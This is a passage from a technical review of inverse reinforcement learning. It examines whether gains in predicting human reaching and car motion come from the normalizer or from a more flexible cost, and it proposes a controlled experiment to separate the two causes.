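Predictions of human reaching can improve without a better normalizer. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues applied MO-IRL to recordings of people pointing at a vertical bar, using a cost function with seven terms, including joint acceleration, torque and energy. With one set of weights for the whole movement, the average joint-angle error was 10.4 degrees. Dividing the movement into six segments with separate weights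 reduced the error to 6.4 degrees, and using eight segments reduced it to 5.6.

The partition function contained only the latest generated trajectory in all three cases, so the improvement comes from the more flexible cost, though some of it may be overfitting. The error was about 8 degrees on trials the algorithm hadn't seen, and about the same for a second person.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to 15 people and five starting postures. With separate weights for each person and posture, the average error was 9.59 degrees, compared with 15.44 for an earlier method with fixed weights. The two methods differ in both the learning method and the form of the cost. The new cost also has a lot of freedom, with a new set of seven weights every two time steps, or 3.5 per step, for an arm with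 only two torques per step.

They also fitted one time-varying cost to everyone and reported a 27.65% reduction in error. That figure appears to rest on a copying mistake, because the overall average printed for this analysis, 11.17 degrees, is identical to the posture 5 result in the analysis with separate weights. The five posture results for the shared cost average 12.5 degrees, about 20% below the baseline. That is still a useful improvement, but it doesn't establish that people minimise this cost, because nobody knows the true cost of a reaching movement.

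In Xu and colleagues' experiments on the Massachusetts data, replacing the best trajectory found by gradient descent with Langevin sampling reduced the three-second error by 3%. Then changing the cost from a weighted sum to a convolutional network, still with Langevin sampling, reduced the error by another 10%, to 0.572 metres. From this rough comparison, the form of the cost seems to matter at least as much as the treatment of Z for predicting where a car will be.

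### A test that would separate the causes

A better experiment would begin with a task small enough for exact computation. A point mass moving around an obstacle on a plane has four state variables and two controls. With 50 grid values per state variable, 20 per control and 40 time steps, the backward recursion takes about 10¹¹ evaluations for each θ, which is practical on modern hardware. The same recursion also provides demonstrations drawn directly from the model, without a Markov chain.

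The experimenters could then add a chosen error e(θ) to log Z while keeping the features, prior and optimizer fixed. If the normalizer's accuracy is what matters, the error in the learned weights should grow with the gradient of e(θ), as the earlier formula predicts. They could also measure the error in log Z that the Laplace approximation or a sampler makes on the same task, and add it to the exact method's log Z. The normalizer explains the approximate method's performance if the two learned rewards agree. Otherwise, the cause is something else, such as the optimizer or the regularization.

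The number of demonstrations should range from three to several hundred, because a biased normalizer matters more as the data accumulate. Some simulated people should follow the maximum entropy model, some should choose a route regardless of its width, and some should know only one route and follow it skilfully. Computing Z exactly should work best for the first group. A local method might do better for the last, since it wouldn't treat the unused route as evidence.

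To separate the effect of the learned cost from that of the policy, experiments should give every learned cost to the same planner, with the same starting controller and number of trials. For the pouring task, one could also train a controller jointly with the cost but estimate Z only from a fixed set of samples. If that controller poured nearly as well as the one from guided cost learning, joint training would explain the 84.7% better than the adaptive sampler would.

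Instead of showing real people the ideal motion, experimenters could explain a scoring rule, let them practise, and pay them according to their score. The true weights would then be known, but people would have to find good movements themselves. Such a study would need to be much larger than the existing one. It would take about 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between double Metropolis–Hastings and sampling in the pushing simulation. With ten people and one result from each, the difference would have to be about three times as large to have the same chance of being detected.
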